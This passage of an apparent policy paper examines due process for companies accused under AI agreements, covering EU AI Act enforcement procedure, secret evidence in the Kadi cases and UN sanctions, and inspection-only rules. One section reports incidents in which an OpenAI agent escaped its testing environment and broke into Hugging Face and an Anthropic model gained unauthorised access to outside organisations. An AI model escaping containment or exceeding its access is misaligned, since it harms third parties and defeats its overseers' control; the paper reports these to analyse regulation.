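The Bank has power over firms because they choose to seek its money. An AI developer does not need a contract from any international body to train a model, so a treaty would have to create something comparable, such as a licence to buy or operate large numbers of chips. The licence could require the company to accept an international body's jurisdiction and give the company the right to defend itself before that body. The EU has used access to its market in this way, and companies defend themselves in the Commission's proceedings.

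### Deciding whose act it was

Monitoring equipment is better at showing what happened than who was responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A perfect log from the technical layers could prove that Company B's chips trained a model but might not show who ordered the run.

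The first possibility to rule out is that a cloud provider's customer carried out the training run. Customers often have good reasons to keep their code and data private, so the provider may not know what a rented chip is computing. Billing records and login credentials could identify the customer. But the provider might still be at fault, because the licensing rules proposed by Trager and colleagues would require data centres to track and report customers who train frontier models. The same run could therefore involve an illegal act by the customer, a failure to report by the provider and poor supervision by the state, each of which deserves a different penalty.

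It is harder to tell a rogue firm from one that the state secretly backs, because both leave the same traces on the chips. Orders, payments and the later use of the model are better evidence, but this evidence usually comes from people. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three layers that rely on people as unclear, since they can fail if accomplices are loyal or lie well. International law makes it harder still to attribute a firm's acts to a state. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that paying for and equipping an armed group did not by itself make a state responsible for the group's acts. The state had to have effective control of the operations in question. Under that test, State A could fund Company B's data centre and still deny responsibility for the run.

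A company could also be blamed for its state's refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of a violation or as a violation itself. If State A turned inspectors away at the border, the refusal would then count against Company B even if the company wanted to let them in. The compliance body should therefore record whether the state or the company refused.

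### When State A blames Company B

Suppose State A tells the compliance body that Company B deceived it, and revokes the company's licence. Company B's billing records show that a customer rented 10,000 of the chips, half of the total. The run would have taken just under nine days on those chips. The company suspects that the customer was a front for State A's security service.

Under certification, State A has a strong incentive to punish Company B quickly, because a harsh penalty shows that its enforcement works and helps it keep its certificate. The billing records, which implicate State A's government, would go to that government's own regulator. Company B could win only if State A's courts were independent enough to rule against the government on a matter of national security.

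Before a tribunal like the Seabed Disputes Chamber, Company B could produce the records itself. State A could respond by ending its sponsorship, so an AI treaty that copied this model should let a company finish its case after losing its sponsor. In a system like the World Bank's, Company B would not need a sponsor, and it would see the accusation and the evidence. But the Bank's system does not judge states, so a body modeled on it could clear Company B but have no power over the security service that had ordered the run. A compliance body would therefore need jurisdiction over both the state and the company, and should hear them in the same case. Even then, State A could threaten the company's staff, who live there, and a right to appear before a tribunal abroad would not protect them.

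### Whether rich companies would obstruct enforcement

Governments could object that the largest AI companies would use standing to wear the compliance body down. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. That is around a hundred times the IAEA's annual regular budget. A company with that much money could contest every measurement and demand every document, while a small firm with a better case could not afford to. If customers also had standing, one order could produce thousands of cases.

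Some of this danger comes from the procedure's design. At the World Bank, a firm that misses its deadline loses by default, and an appeal does not normally lift its temporary suspension. A treaty could set similar deadlines, limit the length of submissions, make companies pay for groundless challenges, and restrict standing to those whom the body accuses or whose property it takes. That restriction on standing would have left Legion LegalTech with no case of its own, which is a real drawback for customers. Small firms would also need help with legal fees.

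Rich companies excluded from the procedure could still influence it by lobbying their governments in private and by suing in national courts, as Anthropic did in two courts at once. Small companies would lose more from exclusion because they have less influence over their governments. Giving companies standing before the compliance body would end national lawsuits only if the treaty made that body the only place to challenge a finding, and national courts might accept such a rule only if the body gave the company a fair hearing.

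## Notice, reply and access to the file

*Notice* means telling a company what the case against it is, so that it can defend itself. Company B needs notice even if it has full standing before a compliance body, because its engineers cannot check a bare accusation of "illegal training". They can look up what the chips were doing if the body gives them the racks, the dates and the method the monitors used to arrive at 3 × 10^24 operations. The right of *reply* then lets the company correct mistakes, for example by showing that the monitors assumed the wrong type of chip.

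*Access to the file* helps the company find evidence the accuser overlooked. Monitors who believe they have caught an illegal run will collect far more material than they cite, and some of it may support the company's defense. For example, a technician may have noted that somebody replaced a power sensor halfway through the alleged run. Company B could not request that note specifically, because it wouldn't know the note existed.

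The most detailed rules for AI on notice, reply and access to the file are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and fines their providers. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Most of the regulation's steps would also work if the accused party were a state.

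### Before there is an accusation

A case usually begins with a request for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, but it is not an accusation. The provider still has to answer, because the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers that ignore a request or give a misleading reply.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. The title is also a little misleading for anyone who knows EU competition law, where a company can decline to answer a "simple request" without being fined.

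A company may therefore hand over evidence against itself before it knows what the Commission suspects. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, however, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but could not force a company to admit an infringement. The same limit would probably apply in AI cases.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Its decision must specify the technical means of access, the components it wants and the time limit. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. This can include source code, model weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test.

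These tests may be the main evidence for a finding, yet the regulation gives the company no express right to watch or repeat them. The company may not have its own record of them either, since the Commission can make it switch off logging. Repeating the tests matters because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and an agent's behaviour depends on the tools and instructions the tester gives it. In competition cases, a 2005 Commission notice makes studies commissioned for the case accessible, together with their methodology. An equivalent commitment for model evaluations would let a company check whether an alarming result came from the model or from the test setup.

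The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The company can submit reasoned objections to an expert. But the Commission may end an appointment on that ground only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria, and even then it doesn't have to. It also judges the objection to its own appointee, and the regulation does not pause the evaluation in the meantime. (The clause on objections cites the wrong paragraph of its own article, a slip that a court would probably read past.)

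The independence rules focus on experts' ties to providers and are less suited to an expert who has already formed a view of the case. The Commission can directly appoint experts from its scientific panel, which can also send it a qualified alert about a dangerous model. The regulation does not stop a scientist who supported an alert from later testing whether it was right.

The Commission can request information, run evaluations and even order interim measures before it has to open proceedings. Once proceedings are open, it has no deadline for saying what it thinks the company did wrong.

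### Twenty-one days and fifty pages

The Commission must send a company its *preliminary findings* before it can impose a fine. Despite their name, these are allegations in the sense used so far, and they are the company's first real notice of the accusation.

The company may reply in writing and attach evidence. The Commission sets a deadline of at least 21 days and can ignore anything that arrives late. The draft had set a minimum of 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's note *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission raised the minimum after a public consultation in March and April. A company can ask for an extension, which the Commission may refuse if it would harm the investigation.

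The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, which is nearly 40,000 words in total. Evidence in annexes does not count towards the limit if it is proportionate. The limit would stop a rich company from overwhelming the AI Office with argument, and few companies defending themselves honestly should need more space.

Time is the greater difficulty, because the company gets access to the file only after it receives the preliminary findings and must read the file and write its reply in the same three weeks. Its outside advisers have a week after getting access to request a version of a document that they can show the company. If the Commission then rejects a confidentiality claim by whoever supplied the document, that person has a week to object, and at least another week must pass before the document is released. The company could therefore receive a document on day 21,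 when its reply is due, unless the Commission extends the deadline.

The regulation contains no express right to an oral hearing. According to its preamble, companies should present their observations "succinctly in writing", for efficiency. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a right to be heard, but EU courts have generally accepted that a written reply can satisfy it. The Commission may choose to meet the company but doesn't have to.

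EU competition procedure gives accused companies more protection. A company that receives a statement of objections, the equivalent of preliminary findings, has at least four weeks to answer and can demand an oral hearing. A *hearing officer*, who works for the Commission but outside the investigating department, runs the hearing and can settle disputes about deadlines, confidentiality and access to documents. The hearing officer also reports to the commissioners on whether the investigators respected the company's procedural rights, and the Commission publishes the final report. Under the AI regulation, the Commission settles all of these disputes itself, and nobody separate from the investigation is responsible for reporting on its fairness.

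An oral hearing in a competition case is less valuable than it may seem, because the commissioners who adopt the decision do not usually attend and the company mostly argues in front of the officials who wrote the objections. A hearing would be worth more in an AI case than in many others, because much may depend on technical questions, such as whether a pattern of chip activity looks like training. Engineers from both sides can often find in an afternoon a misunderstanding that they would miss in several rounds of letters. The lack of a hearing officer is probably a more serious omission than the lack of a hearing. A company that cannot get a document in time needs a decision within days, from someone other than the person who chose to withhold it.

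The regulation's right of reply is also limited to proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. For these orders, the AI Act applies a general rule from EU product law that gives a company at least ten working days to respond, or no time if the matter is too urgent. Withdrawing a leading model from the EU could easily cost its maker more than a fine, but the company has less time to argue against it.

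### What the company may see

On request, the company itself receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. These documents allow it to respond to the Commission's case as stated, but it needs the rest of the file to look for anything the Commission overlooked.

The European Commission shows its unredacted documents to a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company under investigation. They sign terms that forbid them to show the documents to the company or use them for anything except the case. Any of them who joins the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents.

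Company B's case shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. The file might contain code and payment records from the customer that rented half of Company B's chips, and the customer could reasonably object to Company B reading them. An outside engineer could read them on Company B's behalf and discover that the customer had been training a model. But the same engineer might see an odd pattern in the monitors' data and fail to recognise it as a quirk of Company B's software for answering users. Some of Company B's employees would recognise it, but the engineer is not allowed to show it to them. The outside advisers can ask the Commission to release a redacted version or admit another outside expert, but the Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, where the company could not otherwise defend itself properly.

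The Commission can limit what even the outsiders see. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document from them if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. It can also give out redacted documents instead of full ones to avoid disproportionate delay or paperwork, and a busy office might come to use this ground often.

The accused cannot see internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities. This is reasonable, because officials would stop writing down their doubts if they expected the accused to read them. But the regulation allows the Commission to disclose and use whatever it needs "to prove an infringement", and has no matching provision for documents that would help to disprove one. If two members of the scientific panel wrote that a model's alarming behaviour was probably an artefact of the test, the Commission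 could treat their note as internal and withhold it. EU competition law has contained the same one-sided wording since 2003.

A competition case also shows that an incomplete file can help overturn a fine. In 2018 the Commission fined the chipmaker Qualcomm €997 million. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2022, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded meetings and calls with other companies, and those records might have contained information useful to Qualcomm's defence. The court also faulted the Commission for accusing Qualcomm over two markets and then deciding the case on one, without letting the company comment on how that changed the economic analysis. An AI company could face the same problem if the Commission accused it over several models and fined it over only one.

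Anyone who supplies a document can claim that it contains business secrets. The Commission can make them justify the claim document by document and supply a redacted version with a short description of what was removed. If they don't, it may treat the document as not confidential. A company that volunteers documents is taken to agree that the accused may get access to them under these rules, so rivals and customers have some reason to wait for a formal request.

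### Closed cases and old conduct

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. If a firm that builds on the model had complained, that firm can comment before the Commission adopts the decision.

Closing a case gives the company only limited security. The Commission can reopen it if the company breaks its commitments, the remedies don't work, the earlier decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The word "including" before this list leaves room for other grounds. Iran complained to the IAEA's Board about the reopening of matters it thought were settled, and a written list of grounds would have given that dispute a clearer test. Allowing cases to be reopened when risks change is hard to avoid for AI, because users may discover a dangerous ability months after release. But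 it also means that the Commission can clear a provider and reopen the same case six months later because of what it has learned since.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. For conduct that ended in July 2026, a request in October 2026 would move the deadline to October 2031, and further requests could move it as far as July 2036. By then the model would be obsolete, and most of the engineers who trained it would have left. A company that wants to be able to defend itself therefore has to keep its old weights, logs and test results for a decade.

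### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 first tested the procedure. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing.

The AI Office sent its first requests in August to more than 30 recipients, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents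 insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had caused harm, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) takes this list from a report of the Commission spokesperson's remarks. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

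The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the experts warned of inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices at leading labs. If the Commission now appointed one of these experts to evaluate an OpenAI model, the company could object that the expert had already made up their mind. The objection would probably fail, because a general opinion about an industry is not a tie to a provider, but the Commission would still be wise to choose somebody else. The panel's page includes members' declarations of interest, so companies can at least check for financial conflicts.

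The AI Act's application to these incidents is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

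An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison gives a better reason to regulate such tests than to think the Act already does. The exemption depends on whether a company has put the model on the market, and damage in the EU doesn't change that. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which poorly describes an unplanned break-in.

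The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. On this reading, a provider with a covered model on the market has duties that also cover its internal development work. The people who spoke to Bloomberg seem to have had something like this in mind when they described a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that providers had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, though they might not have to report future incidents. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more broadly that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly.

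Much therefore depends on which models escaped, and on whether OpenAI and Anthropic already sold them, or something built from them, in the EU. The companies know this better than the Commission does. If the escaped models were pure research models, Scannell's reading is the more natural one, and a fine would raise a problem of fair notice, because a company should be able to tell from a law what it forbids. The regulation does not provide for an early ruling on such questions. A company can object in its answers to the AI Office, but it may have to give evaluators access to its models and wait for preliminary findings before the Commission formally responds to the objection.

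On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. So as of 6 December neither company had received an accusation it could answer, although newspapers around the world had already linked both to a possible fine.

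Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to follow the requests with the "full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build its own capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. This capacity would help innocent companies too, since an office that cannot verify a true explanation has little reason to accept it.

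### Investigator, prosecutor and judge

If the Commission opens proceedings, it will write the accusation, read the defence and decide the case, having already asked the questions and chosen the evaluators. Company lawyers have criticised this combination of roles in EU competition enforcement for decades. Officials who have spent two years building a case tend to read new evidence as support for it, and closing the case can look like an admission that they wasted that time. These pressures can affect even officials who are trying to be fair.

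Politics can also raise doubts about impartiality. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, argued in October that existing AI law can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic would want an open-minded decision on a similar question, and Virkkunen belongs to the body that would make it. A judge who had made the same remark before a trial might have to step aside, but a regulator can hardly avoid taking such a position because it has to believe that the law applies before it starts to investigate.

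Defenders of the system reply that independent courts review the Commission's decisions, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. Human-rights law supports them. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an administrative authority could investigate and fine a company, provided a court could fully review the decision. The Court of Justice upheld the EU's system of competition fines in the same year. Combining these functions also has a practical benefit, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and splitting these people between a prosecutor and a tribunal might leave both short of expertise.

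The reply is legally sound, but it helps an AI company less than most others. Qualcomm won its case more than four years after the fine, and its chips were still a viable business. A model withdrawn from the market for four years would never return, because its successors would have replaced it. Judges are also poorly placed to repeat a model evaluation years later, so they will rely heavily on the Commission's record. Good procedure before the Commission therefore matters more in these cases than good judicial review afterwards.

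The easiest improvement would be to extend the hearing officer's role to AI cases, since the post already exists and no new tribunal would be needed. A larger change would be to separate the investigators from the people who decide, as the World Bank does. An international compliance body would need something like this separation from the start. The Commission can lawfully both investigate and decide cases because a court can already review its decisions, but a global AI body would have no such court unless its members created one.

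## Evidence the accused may not see

A court can review a finding only if it sees the evidence, and whoever holds the best evidence may refuse to share it. Suppose an American intelligence agency has intercepted a message in which one of Company B's engineers mentions that a training run has finished. Showing State A the message would reveal which channel the Americans were monitoring, and State A would stop using it. But unless State A sees the message, nobody can point out that the engineer was joking or was writing about a run in another building.

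No procedure can fully satisfy both the agency and State A. The conflict matters most when the secret evidence is decisive, because otherwise the accuser can make its case without it.

Trade secrets cause a milder version of the problem. A rival developer might show the compliance body its own training logs to prove that the traffic between Company B's chips looks like training. If those logs leaked, the rival would lose money and a court could order compensation, whereas an informant whose name leaked might be killed. A procedure that is safe enough for trade secrets may therefore be too risky for intelligence.

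### The Kadi cases

The leading case on secret evidence in UN sanctions concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) sets out the history. On 17 October 2001, at the request of the United States, a committee of the UN Security Council put Kadi on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden. Two days later the European Commission added him to the EU's own list, which froze his assets there. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he sued that December.

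The EU's lower court dismissed Kadi's case in 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no choice about carrying out a Security Council resolution, so judges could check the freeze only against the few rules of international law that no state may ever break. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It held that EU courts must, in principle, fully review whether every EU measure respects fundamental rights, even when it carries out a UN decision. It accepted that the EU could freeze assets first and explain afterwards, because a warning would let the owner move the money. But Kadi had waited almost seven years for an explanation. The court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

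The Commission then obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee and sent it to Kadi, who answered on 10 November 2008. The Commission renewed the freeze on 28 November and replied to his answer ten days later. It had no evidence apart from the summary, so it could not check whether the summary was true.

Kadi sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, with twelve other member states supporting them. As European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) recounts, the judges first rejected the argument that EU courts could not review such measures at all, then explained how a court should handle secret evidence.

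Under the Court of Justice's approach, the authority must give the accused at least the summary of reasons, let them comment, and examine the comments carefully and impartially. If the accused sues, the burden is on the authority to show that its reasons are sound. The court can ask the authority for the underlying evidence, and the authority cannot cite secrecy to keep it from the judges. If the authority produces nothing, the court decides on the open material alone.

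If the authority gives the court secret evidence, the court decides whether security requires hiding it from the accused. If secrecy isn't required and the authority still won't disclose the evidence, the court ignores it. If secrecy is required, the court may have a summary given to the accused, and it must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the accused couldn't answer it. The court upholds the listing if at least one of the reasons for it is specific, substantiated and sufficient on its own.

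This last rule helps the accuser, because a government with five reasons can keep the evidence for four of them secret and still win on the fifth.

In Kadi's case all five allegations failed. One was that he had owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists, but the UN summary did not name the firms or the extremists and gave no dates, so he could not have answered it. The other four were specific enough to answer. Kadi admitted that he had helped to found a charity, the Muwafaq Foundation, but denied that it had any link to Al-Qaeda, and the Commission produced no evidence of a link. It also had no evidence to support a statement attributed to a militant leader about the charity's work in Bosnia, or the claim that people might have planned an attack inside a bank in which Kadi held shares.

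The remaining reason was that in 1992 he had hired a man with alleged ties to bin Laden. The judges thought this might have justified the original listing but was too old to justify renewing it in 2008.

The court decided only that nobody had shown it evidence against Kadi, not that he was innocent. The final judgment came in July 2013, nearly twelve years after the listing. The UN had already lifted its own restrictions in 2012, according to FDD's *Europe’s Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013).

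A company could rely on *Kadi* if the EU froze its assets because of a global body's finding. A state might also be able to, since the same court let Venezuela challenge EU sanctions in 2021. But EU judges can cancel only what EU institutions do. If the two-member Council in MIRI's draft treaty made State A give up its chips, Company B would have no EU measure to challenge.

### The UN Ombudsperson

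The 2008 judgment worried the Security Council, because European governments could hardly enforce a list that their courts kept striking down. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to consider requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list, which now also covers ISIL.

The Ombudsperson spends four to six months collecting information from governments and then two to four months in dialogue with the petitioner, usually including an in-person interview. After this, the Ombudsperson sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. A permanent member could veto the removal there. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, the committee had never overturned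 a recommendation as of May 2024.

The most recent detailed figures are in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Доклад Канцелярии Омбудсмена, представляемый в соответствии с резолюцией 2734 (2024) Совета Безопасности* (2025). By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full process, granting 72 and denying 33. One successful petitioner, Lionel Dumont, waited almost fourteen months after the committee received his petition.

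The Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified today, so somebody who did belong to Al-Qaeda can get off the list by leaving the group. People with weak cases may also not bother to apply. The 69% success rate therefore does not mean that 69% of the listings were mistakes, but the committee had kept all 72 listings in place until the Ombudsperson reviewed them.

The Ombudsperson can read some of the secret evidence, but the petitioner doesn't see it. By March 2025 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information. It cannot force a government to share anything, and in the three cases that ended in the previous six months, one government never replied. In 2013 the Court of Justice concluded that the UN's procedure, even with the improvements made by then, did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

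The office is also fragile. Richard Malanjum, who held the post, worked on a consultancy contract that depended on the UN's budget. He had to postpone one petitioner's interview because travel money was short, and in March 2025 he gave notice that he would leave in October. The office checks the work of a Security Council committee, but it relies on the Council to keep renewing its mandate, which runs only to 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024).

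People on the other UN sanctions lists have no Ombudsperson. They apply for removal through an office in the UN Secretariat called the Focal Point, which makes no recommendation that takes effect by default. The reason for the difference is probably mostly political. Many of the other lists name ministers, commanders and their financiers in particular conflicts, and governments want to be able to offer to remove them as part of a peace deal.

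In June 2011, for example, the Security Council moved two sections of the Al-Qaida list to a new list under a separate committee, according to notes to the Focal Point's statistics (United Nations, 2024). Those sections covered the Taliban, whose members could then no longer petition the Ombudsperson. At the time, the United States and the Afghan government hoped to negotiate with the Taliban.

The Council also removes people from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list for political reasons. In 2025 it removed Syria's new president by resolution, according to *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board.

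Members of an AI treaty would also be tempted to use findings as bargaining chips. Unless some court could block the treaty's penalties, they would not face the pressure that produced the Ombudsperson, so the founders would need to create such an office at the start.

### Four ways to handle a secret

The compliance body could give State A a summary of the secret evidence instead of the evidence itself. A summary with only "A source reports illegal training" would be as useless to Company B as the claim about Albanian firms was to Kadi. With "A source reports that half the chips trained a model between 3 and 12 March", Company B could check its records for those days. But if only six people knew those dates, including them might expose the source. The accuser also usually writes the summary and can leave out whatever weakens the accusation, so somebody independent has to compare the summary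 with the original evidence.

Britain has used security-cleared lawyers called *special advocates* since 1997, mostly in immigration and terrorism cases. The advocate reads the secret evidence and argues for the accused, but afterwards cannot discuss the case with them without the court's permission. A special advocate could notice that the intercepted message has no date, but could not ask the engineer what it meant. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that terrorism suspects must know enough about the accusations to give their advocates useful instructions, so the accused still needs a decent summary of the case against them.

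A security-cleared advocate would be harder to arrange between countries because there is no international security clearance. The United States might accept only an advocate it had vetted, and State A would have little reason to trust that person. The Ombudsperson's 22 agreements suggest that governments will share some secrets with a neutral official, but that official does not represent any party.

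The EU's AI procedure already limits some documents to outside advisers. This works reasonably well for a rival's trade secrets, because a court can punish an adviser who leaks them, but it works badly for intelligence when the accused is a state. That state could order advisers who are its citizens to reveal what they had read, and a foreign adviser with family there would be almost as vulnerable to pressure.

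Under an **inspection-only rule**, secret evidence could start an inspection but could not support a finding. The accused could then answer what the inspectors found, and the secret source would not appear in the case. Police often do something similar when an informant's tip leads to a search and prosecutors rely on what the search turned up. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, lets a member request an on-site inspection based on *national technical means*, a state's own intelligence tools such as satellites.

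The inspection-only rule can fail because the evidence may be gone before inspectors arrive. Uranium particles can stay in a building for decades, but someone can carry a trained model away on a few hard drives and wipe the machines. Inspectors can also reveal the source by where they look. If they walked straight to the engineer's desk, State A would guess that the Americans had read the engineer's messages, so the inspectors would have to question dozens of other employees as cover. And a government could invent tips to get inspectors into a rival's data centres.

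In *Kadi*, the Court of Justice allowed secret evidence to support a listing if judges had examined it, which is less strict than an inspection-only rule. That made sense for an asset freeze, which is meant to be preventive, and inspectors had no site to visit to settle whether Kadi had financed terrorism. The inspection-only rule is better suited to findings under an AI treaty, because inspectors can search a data centre and a finding could lead to an airstrike. A short pause in training could rest on secret evidence that an independent reviewer had checked.

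### Intelligence and the case against State A

MIRI's draft treaty relies on national intelligence agencies to find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues expect the agencies to combine their own information with sales records, power consumption and whistleblower reports. In their survey of verification methods, Baker and colleagues say one drawback of national intelligence is that other states have more difficulty verifying it.

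This would be a problem even inside the treaty's Council. If the Americans brought the intercepted message as evidence, China would have to vote on it, and the Americans might give their Chinese colleagues no more information than the Commission had on Kadi. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's staff could borrow intelligence agencies' rules for protecting information. One such rule forbids recipients of a secret from passing it on without the supplier's permission, possibly even to an oversight body such as an appeal panel. A treaty that let secret evidence support findings would therefore have to allow its use only if the panel could see it.

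The inspection-only rule would avoid most of this. The draft already provides for challenge inspections, so it would only need a clause barring the Council from basing a finding on evidence the accused party has had no chance to see. The United States could give the inspectors enough information to justify a visit while withholding the message itself. China could then vote on the inspectors' report, and State A could respond to it.

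At Company B's data centre, the inspectors might find saved copies of a half-trained model, which developers keep in case a run crashes. They might find that the customer who rented half the chips had used them for nine days without a break. Or they might find only records of ordinary user requests, in which case the Council could not make a finding, even if the Americans were certain.

The rule would still leave a gap, because Article VII of the draft requires chips to stay switched off if the treaty's technical body decides it cannot get enough assurance about their use. The Americans could show that body the message in private, and Company B would lose the use of 20,000 chips without any finding. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, that would cost the company nearly $1 million a day. The rule should therefore also cover long shutdowns, and secret evidence should justify only a short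 one while the inspectors work.

### Violations that inspectors would miss

An intelligence officer would probably object that the inspection-only rule protects skilled violators more than careless ones. Skilled violators leave no evidence for inspectors, so a human source or an intercepted call may be the only proof against them. A state that knew such proof was inadmissible could cheat with more confidence.

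The objection is serious for clusters of a certain size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the services to have difficulty below 100. At the speed assumed for Company B's chips, 10,000 chips would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days, 1,000 in 29 days and 100 in over nine months. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at the draft's prices, which almost any government could afford, and the cluster might finish an illegal run before anyone outside the country noticed.

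But the inspectors would not have to prove that the training run happened, because the hidden cluster would itself be a violation. The draft forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A thousand H100s fill about 125 servers, which together weigh about 16 tonnes. One large lorry could take them away overnight, but satellites might see it, and the building would still have the cooling and a power supply of more than a megawatt.

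If a treaty counted refusing inspectors as a violation, a finding against a state that refused them would need no secret evidence. North Korea is the best precedent. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board looked at American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites there and backed a demand to inspect them. North Korea refused, which everyone could see whether or not they trusted the photographs, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance.

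The rule would still let some violators escape, such as a state that had already scattered its chips, or one whose hidden cluster an informant knew about but could not locate. Other governments could still respond without a finding. Under Article VI of the draft, for example, a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States could block sales to a state it suspected. This would penalize the state without giving it a chance to contest the decision, but it would do much less damage than a false finding that led to an airstrike.

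Secret intelligence about hidden weapons has also been badly wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq, governments told UN inspectors which sites to search. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, said in June 2003 that they had found something at only three of those sites, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction. A rule that let secret evidence support a finding would have allowed the Security Council to condemn Iraq on intelligence the inspectors were disproving. Such a rule would also give most of the power to accuse to the few states with large intelligence services, and under the draft treaty the two largest would also be the judges.

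## Records that can be checked independently

A false accusation is easier to expose when both sides can check the records behind it. If Company B's logs for the disputed days are reliable, nobody needs an intercepted message to learn what the chips were doing. But the monitors have no reason to trust Company B's logs, and State A has no reason to trust the monitors' readings. A *verifiable audit record* is a log or measurement whose integrity someone other than its keeper can check. The cryptography for such records is decades old, but it is hard to ensure that a record reflects what the chips did.

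### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

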